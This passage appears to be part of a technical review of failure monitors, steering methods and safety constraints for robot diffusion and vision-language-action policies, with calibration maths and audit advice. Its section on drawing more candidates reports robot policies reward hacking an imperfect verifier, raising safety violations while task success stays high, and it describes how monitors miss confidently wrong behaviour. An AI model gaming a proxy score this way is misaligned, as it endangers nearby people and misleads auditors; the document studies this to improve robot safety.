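FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, combines action entropy with a test of whether the observation is unfamiliar. For this test, a fixed network with random weights converts the policy's internal description of the observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The test's score is the size of the second network's error, which tends to be larger when an observation is unlike any in those runs.

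Policies can handle many unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER raises an alarm only if the observation score and the entropy are both high over a recent window. Across five tasks, it detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A version that required only one high score, with a stricter type of threshold, detected 93% of failures and raised alarms earlier, but gave false alarms in 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using the more sensitive version when a failure could endanger people.

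Seligmann and colleagues look for unfamiliar features in the last layer of a VLA. These features normally depend on the noise as well as the observation. To remove that variation, the monitor runs the network's first denoising step with the same noise vector every time. It then computes

s = max_i (f_i − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (f_i − μ_i)

Here f_i is the feature vector for action i in the chunk, and μ_i and Σ_i are its mean and covariance over the training data. The formula measures how far the features lie from their average, relative to their usual spread.

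VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this distance or the chunk difference is too high. The chunk difference worked well when a failing robot moved jerkily, and the feature distance worked well when the robot kept retrying the same action. Combining them did not always help. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for the chunk difference alone and 0.74 for the combination.

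### Probing the network's hidden state

The monitors above learn what is normal from successful runs or training data. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that also learns from failures. It computes a failure score from the VLA's last hidden layer. On simulated tasks that it had not trained on, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. It adds less than a millisecond per decision, whereas drawing ten samples instead of one slowed two VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

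The drawback is the effort of collecting failures. The physical experiments used 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, or 780 in total. If the failures of interest are dangerous, most have to come from simulation.

Training also labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part before anything goes wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by training the monitor to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one. A second training objective separates the scores before and after their sharpest rise. The monitor raised alarms close to when human annotators thought the failure began, although the training data did not mark that point.

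### Measuring how much the sampling path bends

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, get a score from the denoising steps that the policy already computes. If only one action is possible, an ideal flow-matching model moves the noise towards it in a straight line at constant speed. Any change of velocity along the way is a sign of uncertainty. For a sampler with n steps and velocities v_1 to v_n, the score is

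n · Σ_(k=2…n) ‖v_k − v_(k−1)‖ / Σ_(k=1…n) ‖v_k‖

The draw in the first section's table scores 3.0, but the same start would score 0 if +1 were the only valid action. The high score comes entirely from the second valid route, so this measure is ambiguous in the same way as disagreement among samples.

The score also does not separate good draws from bad ones well in this example. A draw that starts from 0.01 ends between the modes, at about 0.32, and scores 4.8, while one that starts from 0.1 passes the obstacle correctly and scores 4.4.

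Rao and colleagues compared the bending with the spread of resampled actions in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation was positive in all of them, ranging from 0.38 to 0.83. The score can also show which part of a robot is affected. When an operator covered the left wrist camera of a two-armed robot, the left arm's score triggered an alarm after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's after 16.5 seconds.

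### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose an operator has 50 successful runs and accepts false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They note the highest score in each run and sort the 50 values. The threshold is the value at position

⌈(50 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 49

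counting from the smallest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, which happens with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th value would raise this to 5.9%.

A 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs, but Agia et al. and Römer et al. used only ten for their physical robots. With ten runs, even the highest observed score guarantees a limit no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%.

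The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs the operator might have collected. With 50 independent runs, the true false-alarm rate has about a 28% chance of being above 5%.

This calculation does not involve failed runs, so a score made of random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee, but would detect about 4% of failures. Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, and the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs, only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

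Some monitors vary their threshold during the run. Rao and colleagues warn against this on long tasks, because successful runs end early and leave no data for setting the later thresholds. They instead keep a running total that grows only while the score stays above its normal level, and compare that total with one constant threshold.

### When conditions change

The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. A cluttered table, different lighting or a reworded instruction can change the scores of successful runs, and the false-alarm rate can then rise above the limit. The scores of failed runs may also fall, so the monitor misses more of them.

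Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare the SAFE monitor for such changes. They added distracting objects, changed the background and reworded instructions, then ran the policy again and used the new runs for training and calibration. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Physical robot test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
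|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in both tests, but for π0 it still scored lower than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, though it would be useless in practice. The low scores still show that neither monitor was reliable under these conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes unlike those in the data they collected. In another experiment, a monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on the physical robot did better than one that used only the smaller set of physical runs.

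### Comparing the monitors

The table gives results from several different tests. Only the rows that share a test are comparable.

| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm | Added computation | Needs failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Physical robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s after start | A batch of extra samples | No |
| Sentinel | Same as STAC | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s after start | Extra samples and a video model | No |
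| FIPER | Five simulated and physical tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length | Extra samples and two small networks | No |
| SAFE | Nine combinations of model and setting | 64% | 10% target | 17–31 chunks before end* | Under 1 ms | Yes |
| Path bending | Same as SAFE | 69% | 10% target | 18–34 chunks before end* | Almost none | No |
| VLA-FAIL | Six physical tasks, two VLAs | Precision-recall area 0.63–1.00 | Varies with threshold | Varies with threshold | 1.3–2.2% more time | No |

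*Range of medians in the eight simulated settings.

In the test with nine combinations, STAC and FIPER each detected an average of 57% of failures. FIPER detected 91% in its own test, but with many more false alarms, so the two figures don't conflict. Results varied widely across the nine combinations. Path bending detected 94% of failures on the physical robot and 40% in one of the simulated settings. SAFE detected 83% of π0.5's failures in a simulated kitchen, where path bending detected 49%. On the physical robot, SAFE detected only 38%, but it had just three successful and three failed runs to learn from. An operator therefore has to test a monitor on the policy and tasks it will be used for.

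### Failure signatures in the motion

Some monitors use only signals computed from the commands sent to the motors. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested several such signals on three simulated policies. The table shows how often each signal was higher in a failed run than in a successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
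| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

VQ-BeT chooses among discrete action codes, so a failing run can jump abruptly between them. Diffusion Policy smooths its actions as it denoises them and tends to fail with smooth motions that stall. A jerk monitor that works for VQ-BeT is therefore useless for Diffusion Policy. Gupta tested ACT on a different task from the other two policies, so ACT's results may partly reflect the task. The signals cover whole runs, so they don't show how early they would have given a warning.

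Speed limits predicted failure poorly, but they are still useful because a slower arm does less damage when it hits someone, whether or not the task succeeds.

### Task failure is not the same as harm

Nearly all these monitors are designed to predict whether the robot will complete its task. A run can therefore count as a success even if the robot brushes a knife past someone's hand, while a harmless mistake like dropping a sponge can count as a failure. If the calibration runs include such near misses, the threshold is set as if they were normal. Auditors should label every calibration run for danger as well as success, and report how many dangerous runs the monitor detects.

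A policy that is confident in the wrong mode can look normal. If a policy always passes an obstacle on the side close to a person, its samples agree, its successive chunks match, and the scene may be familiar. In one of Rao and colleagues' simulated runs, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning another one off, and the path-bending score stayed low. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

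To catch a rare unsafe action, a monitor has to check the chunk that the robot is about to execute. The feature distance in VLA-FAIL depends only on the observation, so it is the same whether the policy draws a safe action or an unsafe one. STAC and FIPER examine batches of samples, but an action that occurs once in 100,000 draws will almost never appear in a batch, and if it did, it would barely change the score.

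The reported warning times can also mislead because they are measured to the end of the run, which for a failed run is often the time limit, long after the damage. In one example from Rao and colleagues, a pitcher slipped from the gripper and the alarm came several chunks later. That alarm counts as early because the run had not yet ended, but it came too late to save the pitcher. For safety, the useful measure is the time between the alarm and the first moment of harm.

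### What the machine should do after an alarm

*SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help as possible responses to an alarm. Stopping is the simplest but not always safe. An arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing, and a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash. The operator needs a response for each situation in which an alarm could occur.

Sampling a new action chunk helps only if an unlucky draw caused the alarm. Backing away and trying again changes both the scene and the sampling noise, but it requires a clear path back.

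Asking a person for help takes time and works only if alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously. With two thresholds, the robot can slow down at the lower one, where a false alarm does little harm, and stop and call a person at the higher one. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using the person's corrections to retrain the policy. Retraining changes the scores, so the operator then has to recalibrate the monitor.

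Some dangers develop too quickly for any of these responses. An arm moving at half a meter per second reaches a hand 30 centimeters away in 0.6 seconds. If the policy samples every half second, the monitor produces one or two scores in that time, and the arm still needs room to brake. Such cases need a safety filter that checks each command before the robot carries it out.

An auditor can test the machine's response to an alarm separately from the monitor by triggering alarms at random moments in simulated runs. The auditor measures how long the machine takes to reach a safe state and checks whether the response causes a collision or a dropped load. The auditor then repeats the test in scenes where the policy is known to be dangerous, this time letting the monitor raise the alarms, and counts how often the machine reaches a safe state in time.

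## Steering which behavior is sampled

A monitor can stop a robot, but steering can make the policy sample a better action without changing its weights. Operators can push the action in a chosen direction during denoising (guidance), draw several actions and execute the best one (sample-and-select), or choose the initial noise (noise steering). Developers mostly steer to raise success rates, but doing so with any of these methods can make a policy more dangerous.

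### Guidance

Guidance needs a function that scores actions. This can be a formula, such as the distance to a person, or a verifier, here a network that predicts success. Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026), in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, repeat four operations at every denoising step:

1. Predict the clean action â from the current noisy action.
2. Compute the direction in which changing â raises the score fastest.
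3. Move the prediction that way: â ← â + λ∇log C(s, â, t).
4. Take the usual denoising step, using the moved prediction.

Here C is the verifier's estimate of the probability of success, s is the observation, t is the time in the rollout and λ sets the strength of the correction. Real-time chunking applies a similar correction, but it scores actions by how close they are to the previous chunk.

The verifier learned from executed actions, which contain no sampling noise, so it scores the predicted clean action. When Attarian and colleagues trained a verifier on noisy actions instead, it predicted success from the observation alone, which made it useless for steering.

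In the obstacle example, suppose guidance adds 0.2 to every predicted clean action to favor the +1 side. Then 61% of draws pass on that side instead of 50%, as with the manipulated image in an earlier section. But the last step also adds 0.2, so most draws end near +1.2 or −0.8, and those on the −1 side pass closer to the obstacle than any demonstration did. Guiding only the first four of the five steps would still send 61% of draws to the +1 side, but the final actions would return to about −1 and +1.

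Attarian and colleagues tested guidance with π0.5 on 11 simulated tasks outside its fine-tuning data. Guidance raised the success rate from 25.5% to 75.3%, while selecting the best of ten draws reached 56.3%. On two camera-based tasks with smaller diffusion policies, selection did better than guidance.

A poor verifier does more damage with guidance than with selection. In a task where two robot arms hand over a hammer, guidance reduced success from 56.6% to 13.6% when the verifier had been trained on rollouts from a different, more skilled policy. Selecting the best of ten draws with the same verifier reduced it only to 54.3%. This is probably because selection can only choose actions that the policy produced, while guidance can push an action into a region where neither network has training data. Even with an accurate score, guidance only makes unsafe actions less likely, unlike the hard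 constraints in the next section.

### Drawing several actions and selecting one

Sample-and-select, also called best-of-N, works as follows:

1. Draw N action chunks for the same observation, each with its own noise.
2. Score each chunk with a verifier.
3. Execute the chunk with the highest score, observe again and repeat.

To train the verifier, Attarian and colleagues run the policy and label every action by whether its rollout succeeded. In a simple navigation task, the policy could go through a wide gap or a narrow one, and small disturbances often made it fail at the narrow one. Using the verifier to select from 30 sampled actions raised success from 59% to 90%, partly because more rollouts went through the wide gap. On five tasks with a physical two-armed robot, verifiers trained on only 60 rollouts per task raised success by 25 to 80 percentage points over 20 trials per task.

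*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) splits the benefit of selection into two parts:

gain = (best candidate − average candidate) − (best candidate − chosen candidate)

Each term is a probability of success, averaged over many decisions. If three candidates would succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, choosing perfectly would gain 30 percentage points over choosing at random. A verifier that chose the middle candidate would gain nothing.

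Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how much a world action model called Cosmos Policy could gain from choosing among 16 candidate actions. They restored a simulator to the same state and tried each candidate. Choosing the best one every time would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%. The choice affected the outcome in only 6 of the 48 states, because in the others the candidates all succeeded or all failed. The scores they tested for choosing a candidate, including ratings by a vision-language model, recovered little of the gain.

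Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*, train a verifier to concentrate on states where the choice is likely to matter. At each recorded state, they draw several actions and measure how much the policy's internal features vary between them. The state then gets a training weight of

w = exp(β·ũ)

where ũ is the number of standard deviations by which this variation exceeds the rollout's average. With β = 1, a state one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average state.

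The table shows success rates for π0 on ten long simulated tasks. A single draw succeeded 83.5% of the time.

| How the candidate is chosen | 4 draws | 8 draws | 16 draws | 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVeR | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Verifier that weights all states equally (SVM) | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Candidate in the densest group (KDPE) | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |

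Choosing from the densest group needs no verifier, but with 32 draws it did slightly worse than a single draw. On a physical arm, DiVeR with 16 draws raised π0.5's success rate from 58.3% to 71.9%. With 96 trials each, the difference is barely statistically significant by the usual threshold.

Selection can't help if all the candidates are alike. Attarian and colleagues found that diffusion policies trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, so they stopped training early to preserve some variety, which slightly reduced success.

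### Choosing the initial noise

With a deterministic sampler, choosing the initial noise chooses the action for a given observation. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, which trains a small network to choose the noise by trial and error:

1. The small network receives the observation and outputs a noise vector.
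2. The frozen policy turns the noise into an action, and the robot executes it.
3. The training program records the observation, noise, reward and next observation.
4. Another network, the critic, learns to predict future reward from the observation and noise. The small network then shifts towards noise with a higher predicted reward.

Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action. One version of DSRL uses this by training a critic to estimate the value of actions, then running the frozen policy on untried noise to see which action it produces. On one simulated task, this version needed about half as much experience.

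A physical robot's success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10 after about 40 training episodes. With π0, success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20 after 80 episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues needed only to set the noise and read the resulting action, so the method could work through a hosted service that exposes the noise as an input.

Patil and colleagues showed that using a single constant noise vector often improves a policy's performance. Their simplest search draws a set of random vectors, uses each one throughout several rollouts, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. They call this vector a golden ticket if it also beats ordinary random noise from new starting states. They found one for 46 of 51 tasks. For a physical robot picking up a block, a search of six vectors using 150 rollouts found one that raised success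 from 80% to 98% in 50 new trials.

Patil and colleagues tried 300 vectors on the obstacle course, which produced many different routes. A developer who later prefers another route can rescore the recorded rollouts without running the robot again, whereas DSRL requires a new training run.

The block-picking search also found a vector with which the robot succeeded in only 2 of 50 trials. Changing one stored vector can therefore make a good policy fail almost every time, so the operator should protect that vector as carefully as the weights.

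### Why large policies are harder to steer

Liu and colleagues, who developed LoRN, give two reasons why noise steering often fails on large policies. First, a network that sets each noise entry separately has to search a space with as many dimensions as there are entries, which is more than 500,000 for the video noise of the world action model Cosmos3-Edge. Second, DSRL doesn't control the length of the noise, and some of these policies tolerate only a narrow range of lengths.

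DSRL can search a smaller space by choosing one short noise vector and repeating it for every action in the chunk. But the policy was not trained on repeated noise. When Liu and colleagues connected an untrained DSRL network to π0, success fell from 29% to 5% on one task and from 71% to 22% on another, so learning started from a much worse policy.

In LoRN, the steering network outputs a short list of numbers u, with 32 entries for video noise. A fixed random matrix P, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, turns this list into a full-size direction d = Pu/‖u‖. LoRN then mixes the direction with fresh Gaussian noise ε:

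z = √(1−s²)·ε + s·√N·d

N is the number of noise entries, and s sets the steering strength between 0 and 1. Whatever the network outputs, the steered noise has an expected squared length of (1−s²)N + s²N = N, the same as ordinary noise.

Thirty-two numbers can be enough because helpful noise is often common. If a share p of all noise improves on the policy's average result in some state, the probability that a random r-dimensional subspace contains none of it is at most (1−p)^r. For p = 20% and r = 32, that is 0.08%. The subspace therefore probably contains good noise, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the network will find it.

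This also explains why Patil and colleagues could search at random among vectors with 1,600 entries. The success of a random search depends on the share of vectors that are good, not on how many entries each has. On one π0 task, more than half of 200 random vectors beat ordinary noise, compared with 2.5% for a small policy whose noise has only 28 entries.

Liu and colleagues compared LoRN with DSRL on ten combinations of world action model and task. The average success rate was 43.0% without steering, 50.1% when DSRL chose the action noise and 69.2% when LoRN chose the video noise. LoRN improved success less when it steered the action noise, so the choice of input contributed to the gain. LoRN networks trained only in simulation also worked on a physical robot. A GR00T model that had failed all ten trials of putting a cube in a bowl succeeded in six with LoRN and four with DSRL.

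### More candidates can mean more danger

Drawing more candidates also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the policy samples a certain unsafe action with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that it appears among 16 draws is

1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%

If the verifier scores this action above every safe one, the robot executes it whenever it appears among the 16 draws. At 7,200 decisions an hour, that is about 114 times an hour instead of seven. If the verifier always ranks it last, the robot executes it only when all 16 draws are unsafe, which would almost never happen with independent draws. Whether selection makes this action more or less common depends on how the verifier ranks it, and a verifier's average accuracy doesn't show that.

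*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem by introducing errors into a verifier. In one group of human-safety tasks, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. On a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. The robot completed that task every time, so an audit that measured only success would have missed the increase.

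The paper highlights groups and tasks where the effect was strong, so these figures don't show how common the effect is. With a perfect verifier, more candidates reduced violations from 10.3% to 4.5% across all 60 cases, so the danger comes from combining many candidates with an imperfect verifier.

Training the verifier on more data can help. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), using a verifier trained on 500 comparisons to choose among 16 candidates gave worse results than executing a candidate at random. With 2,000 comparisons, the verifier's choice was better than a random one for every number of candidates tested.

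But a verifier's accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee this. The same paper compared a verifier that reads camera images with one that reads the simulator's state, and the two ranked unseen pairs almost equally well, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Yet when a planner searched hard for actions that the image-based verifier rated highly, the robot opened a drawer in only one of ten runs.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot verifiers, finds that researchers have barely measured how far a policy can exploit them. It proposes checking trained policies with a panel of verifiers that were not used in training. An auditor can adapt this to action selection by increasing the number of candidates and judging the chosen actions with a separate measure, such as simulated contact force. If the verifier's scores keep rising but the separate measure gets worse, the operator is drawing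 too many candidates for that verifier.

### Side effects of choosing the noise

Noise steering can worsen a hazard that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on either side equally often, and succeeds 95% of the time on the side near a person and 90% of the time on the other. A search for the constant noise with the highest success rate would find one that sends the robot to the side near the person. Success would rise from 92.5% to 95%, but the robot would pass close to the person every time instead of half the time.

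A developer could detect this tradeoff with little extra work by recording the hazard during the search. Patil and colleagues used the same rollouts to score 400 noise vectors for both success and speed, and a developer could score distance to a person in the same way. A rare hazard would still be easy to miss. If a vector causes a dangerous action in 1% of rollouts, there is a 78% chance that the action won't occur in any of 25 rollouts.

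A policy that samples random noise might produce an unsafe action once in 100,000 draws for a given observation. With a constant noise vector and a deterministic sampler, it produces that action either every time or never, so repeating the test in exactly the same scene gives no new information. The auditor has to vary the scene instead, because a small change in lighting or object position could make the chosen vector produce an unsafe action.

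Steering is also a poor remedy for mode collapse. The collapsed Push-T policies produced nearly the same action whatever the noise, so neither selecting among samples nor steering the noise would have changed their behavior much. Gökmen and colleagues show that an action with zero probability stays unreachable even when they alter the network's internal features.

However, a few failed rollouts don't prove that a mode is lost. The GR00T model failed all ten times before steering but still had a usable behavior. An auditor can search the noise directly for the missing mode, but finding it doesn't show that the policy performs that behavior safely.

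### Choosing a steering method

The best choice depends on what the operator can access, how quickly the robot has to act and what kind of reward is available.

| Method | Access to the policy | Added time per decision | What it needs to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Every denoising step | One score gradient per step | A differentiable cost, or rollouts labeled by outcome |
| Sample-and-select | Repeated queries; some verifiers also need internal features | Extra draws plus the verifier | Rollouts labeled by outcome |
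| Constant noise | Control of the initial noise | Almost none | A reward for each rollout during the search |
| DSRL or LoRN | Control of the initial noise | One pass through a small network | Rewards from many training rollouts |

If the operator can only query the policy, sample-and-select is the obvious choice, but the verifier has to be fast enough. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed several verifiers that chose between two π0.5 candidates. A single draw took a median of 681 milliseconds, including simulator time. Two draws took 718 milliseconds with a small verifier and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 as the verifier.

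The small verifier also had the highest success rate, 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for a single draw and 77.5% for choosing between the two candidates at random. The gain over a single draw could be due to chance. The random choice is a useful control because it shows whether an improvement comes from the verifier or from some other change in how the system runs.

A constant noise vector suits a robot that has no time for extra computation, provided the same vector works in every scene the robot will encounter. DSRL and LoRN can adapt the noise to each scene but need more training. If the developer can provide a cost function that reliably measures danger, guidance can use it without waiting for the robot to fail. An operator with access to intermediate features can instead steer a compressed version of the features that describe the observation. *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues,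 2026) used this method and raised average success on four physical tasks by 33.7 percentage points.

### Which tests to repeat

A steered policy is a different system from the one the auditor tested, even though its weights have the same hash. The specification has to include the steering code, its settings, and any verifier, noise network or constant vector it uses. For sample-and-select, the log should include every candidate and its score, so an investigator can see whether the robot had a safer option.

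Measurements of the frozen denoiser alone, such as its response range, remain valid. The auditor needs to repeat the tests that depend on which actions the robot executes:

- **Modes:** Count them again, and look for in-between actions and switches between chunks. Guidance can create new in-between actions, and a verifier can prefer different modes at successive decisions.
- **Rates of unsafe actions:** Estimate them with the noise and selection rule used in operation. Limits calculated for ordinary random draws no longer apply.
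- **Searches for failures:** Run them against the complete system. A misleading object or a manipulated image may now fool the verifier as well as the policy.
- **Monitors:** Collect new calibration runs and set new thresholds. A monitor that compares several samples stops working if they all use the same constant noise, because a deterministic sampler will make them identical.
- **Timing:** Measure the delay again, including the slowest decisions, because extra computation can make the robot act on older observations.

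If the steering network keeps learning during operation, every update can change these results. The operator should freeze it before the audit and deploy that exact version.

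## Constraining samples to safe actions

Guidance and verifiers can make unsafe actions less likely, but they don't rule them out. A constraint excludes every action that breaks a stated condition, such as keeping the gripper at least 5 cm from a person. It works only if its assumptions hold, for example that the cameras have located the person correctly.

Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Guided Diffusion*, describe both as changes to the policy's distribution π over actions u:

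preference: p(u) ∝ π(u) · exp(−η·c(u))

constraint: p(u) ∝ π(u) · 1[u is safe]

Here c is a cost and η sets the strength of the preference. Suppose 97.6% of a policy's samples pass an obstacle on the side near a person, with c = 1, and 2.4% pass on the safe side, with c = 0. The robot would still pass near the person 21.5% of the time with η = 5 and 0.18% of the time with η = 10. The constraint reduces this to zero. In a one-dimensional example, Thakker and colleagues found that a weak penalty allowed violations and a strong one eliminated valid modes.

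Methods that focus on the worst outcomes can also be preferences rather than hard constraints. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) steers a planner towards plans whose worst cases have a better average result, which reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

### Rejecting unsafe samples

The simplest way to impose a constraint is to draw an action, check it, and draw again if it is unsafe. The safe actions keep their relative probabilities, so this produces only actions that the policy could have sampled without the constraint.

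If a draw is safe with probability p, rejection sampling needs 1/p draws on average to find a safe action. In the example, p is 2.4%, so it needs about 42 draws. At the 0.15 seconds per draw that Gökmen and colleagues measured for π0.5, 42 draws take 6.3 seconds. A robot that needs a new chunk every half second has time for only three draws, which gives it a 7% chance of finding a safe one. Drawing in parallel helps, but a batch of 32 would still contain no safe action 46% of the time.

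An average value of p can also hide differences between policies. In the Push-T experiments on mode collapse, ten policies took the rarer direction 2.4% of the time on average, but two of them took it about 12% of the time and the other eight never did. If single draws followed the same pattern, rejection sampling would take about eight draws with the first two policies and might never finish with the rest.

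Rejection sampling needs a limit on the number of draws and a safe action to fall back on. Best-of-N selection usually has no such fallback, so it executes the best-scoring candidate even if every candidate is unsafe.

### Correcting the action during denoising

Projection replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, and the final action depends on when the projection happens. Suppose the robot in the obstacle example must stay at least 0.5 from the obstacle's center. With five sampling steps, a draw that starts from 0.01 ends at about 0.32. Projecting the finished action moves it to 0.5, the edge of the allowed region. If the sampler instead projects the initial noise and the result of every step, the denoiser moves the same draw to 1.

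Thakker and colleagues used this idea with NoMaD, a diffusion model that plans a path towards the place shown in a goal image. A separate program estimates the risk of each path from a terrain map. A path counts as safe if its average cost over the worst outcomes stays below a limit. The sampler corrects unsafe paths differently as denoising proceeds:

1. In the early steps, it draws fresh noise for the step until the path is safe.
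2. In the middle steps, it moves the path back towards the previous step's path, which was safe.
3. In the last steps, it shrinks the path towards standing still.

The last correction assumes that standing still is safe, which is reasonable for a planetary rover but not for a car in a traffic lane.

The tests used a four-legged robot in NASA's Mars Yard, which has Mars-like terrain. A safety failure was a fall or a step onto a high-risk hazard. On the easier course, the failure rate dropped from 30% with a fine-tuned NoMaD to 6.67% with the corrections, while the share of trials that reached the goal dropped from 70% to 66.67%. On the harder course, the failure rate dropped from 48.57% to 14.28%, and goal success from 25.92% to 23.07%. The remaining failures probably came from errors in the risk map or in how the robot followed its path, since the method only excludes paths that the program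 classifies as unsafe.

Cutting off each path just before the first predicted collision is much simpler than correcting the path during denoising, and it did almost as well in simulation. Both methods eliminated safety failures, and the robot reached the goal in 46.67% of trials with the cutoff and 50% with the corrections. Thakker and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to NoMaD's failure to learn several routes around an obstacle. Correcting the path has little advantage if the policy has learned only one route.

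*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) corrects the path at each denoising step with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot's motion. Such a controller can fail to find a safe path if it starts from a poor one, so early corrections also make later ones easier. The method improved both safety and task success in simulations of a robot arm with fixed and moving obstacles.

### Control barrier functions

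A control barrier function limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. Suppose the robot's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control command, and b(x) is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. Then b is a control barrier function if every safe state has an allowed command that satisfies

∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which b changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. b can fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but cannot fall at the limit. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality stays safe.

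For example, let b be the distance to a motionless hand minus a 5 cm margin, and let α(b) be 2b per second. An arm 30 cm from the hand may approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 10 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at 5 cm the arm has to stop.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the inequality to the sampler. The changing quantity is now the noisy path, and time runs through the denoising steps. At each step, a small optimization finds the change u closest to the usual denoising change v:

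minimize ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(x)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0 for every point x on the path

The path starts as noise, so many of its points begin with b below zero. The inequality then forces b to rise. If α(b) = εb, any violation shrinks at least exponentially, but the proof shows only that it approaches zero, so the finished path can end slightly past the limit. The operator should therefore set the limit with a small margin.

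The table shows results for planning a path through a maze. A negative margin means that the path broke the constraint.

| Method | Safety margin | Score | Time per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion planner | −0.983 | 1.016 | 0.007 s |
| Guidance | −0.789 | 0.502 | 0.053 s |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | −0.0000002 | 0.770 | 0.106 s |

The scores varied too much between runs to determine how much the constraint reduced performance. The slowdown is clearer: at these speeds, a plan with 256 steps would take about 27 seconds with SafeDiffuser, compared with 1.8 seconds without it. In another test, where a simulated arm had to stay within its joint limits, the constraint raised the average reward from 0.650 to 0.925.

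Enforcing the constraint from the start of denoising can trap part of a path on the wrong side of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two versions that relax the constraint early on and tighten it by the end. All versions need a known, differentiable constraint. They also enforce it only at the planned points, so a separate controller has to keep the robot safe between those points.

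### Filtering the finished action

A safety filter can also act after sampling. It needs no access to the policy, so it works even with a hosted model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for VLAs, called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids, then uses a control barrier function to find the safe command closest to the one the VLA chose.

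Tests of the AEGIS filter with the policy π0.5 covered 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. When the policy controlled the gripper's position and rotation, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. With position control only, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. The filter added about 0.36 milliseconds per step. Task success with full control also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because without the filter the robot often knocked over obstacles, which could then hide the objects it had to pick up. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

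Another kind of filter changes the robot's speed but keeps its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call theirs PACS. It turns the chunk into a smooth trajectory, then repeats three operations up to 1,000 times a second:

1. Calculate every place that the person could reach, given limits on human speed and on measurement error.
2. Check whether the robot could continue briefly and then brake along its path without a dangerous contact.
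3. If so, continue. If not, carry out the last braking motion that passed the check.

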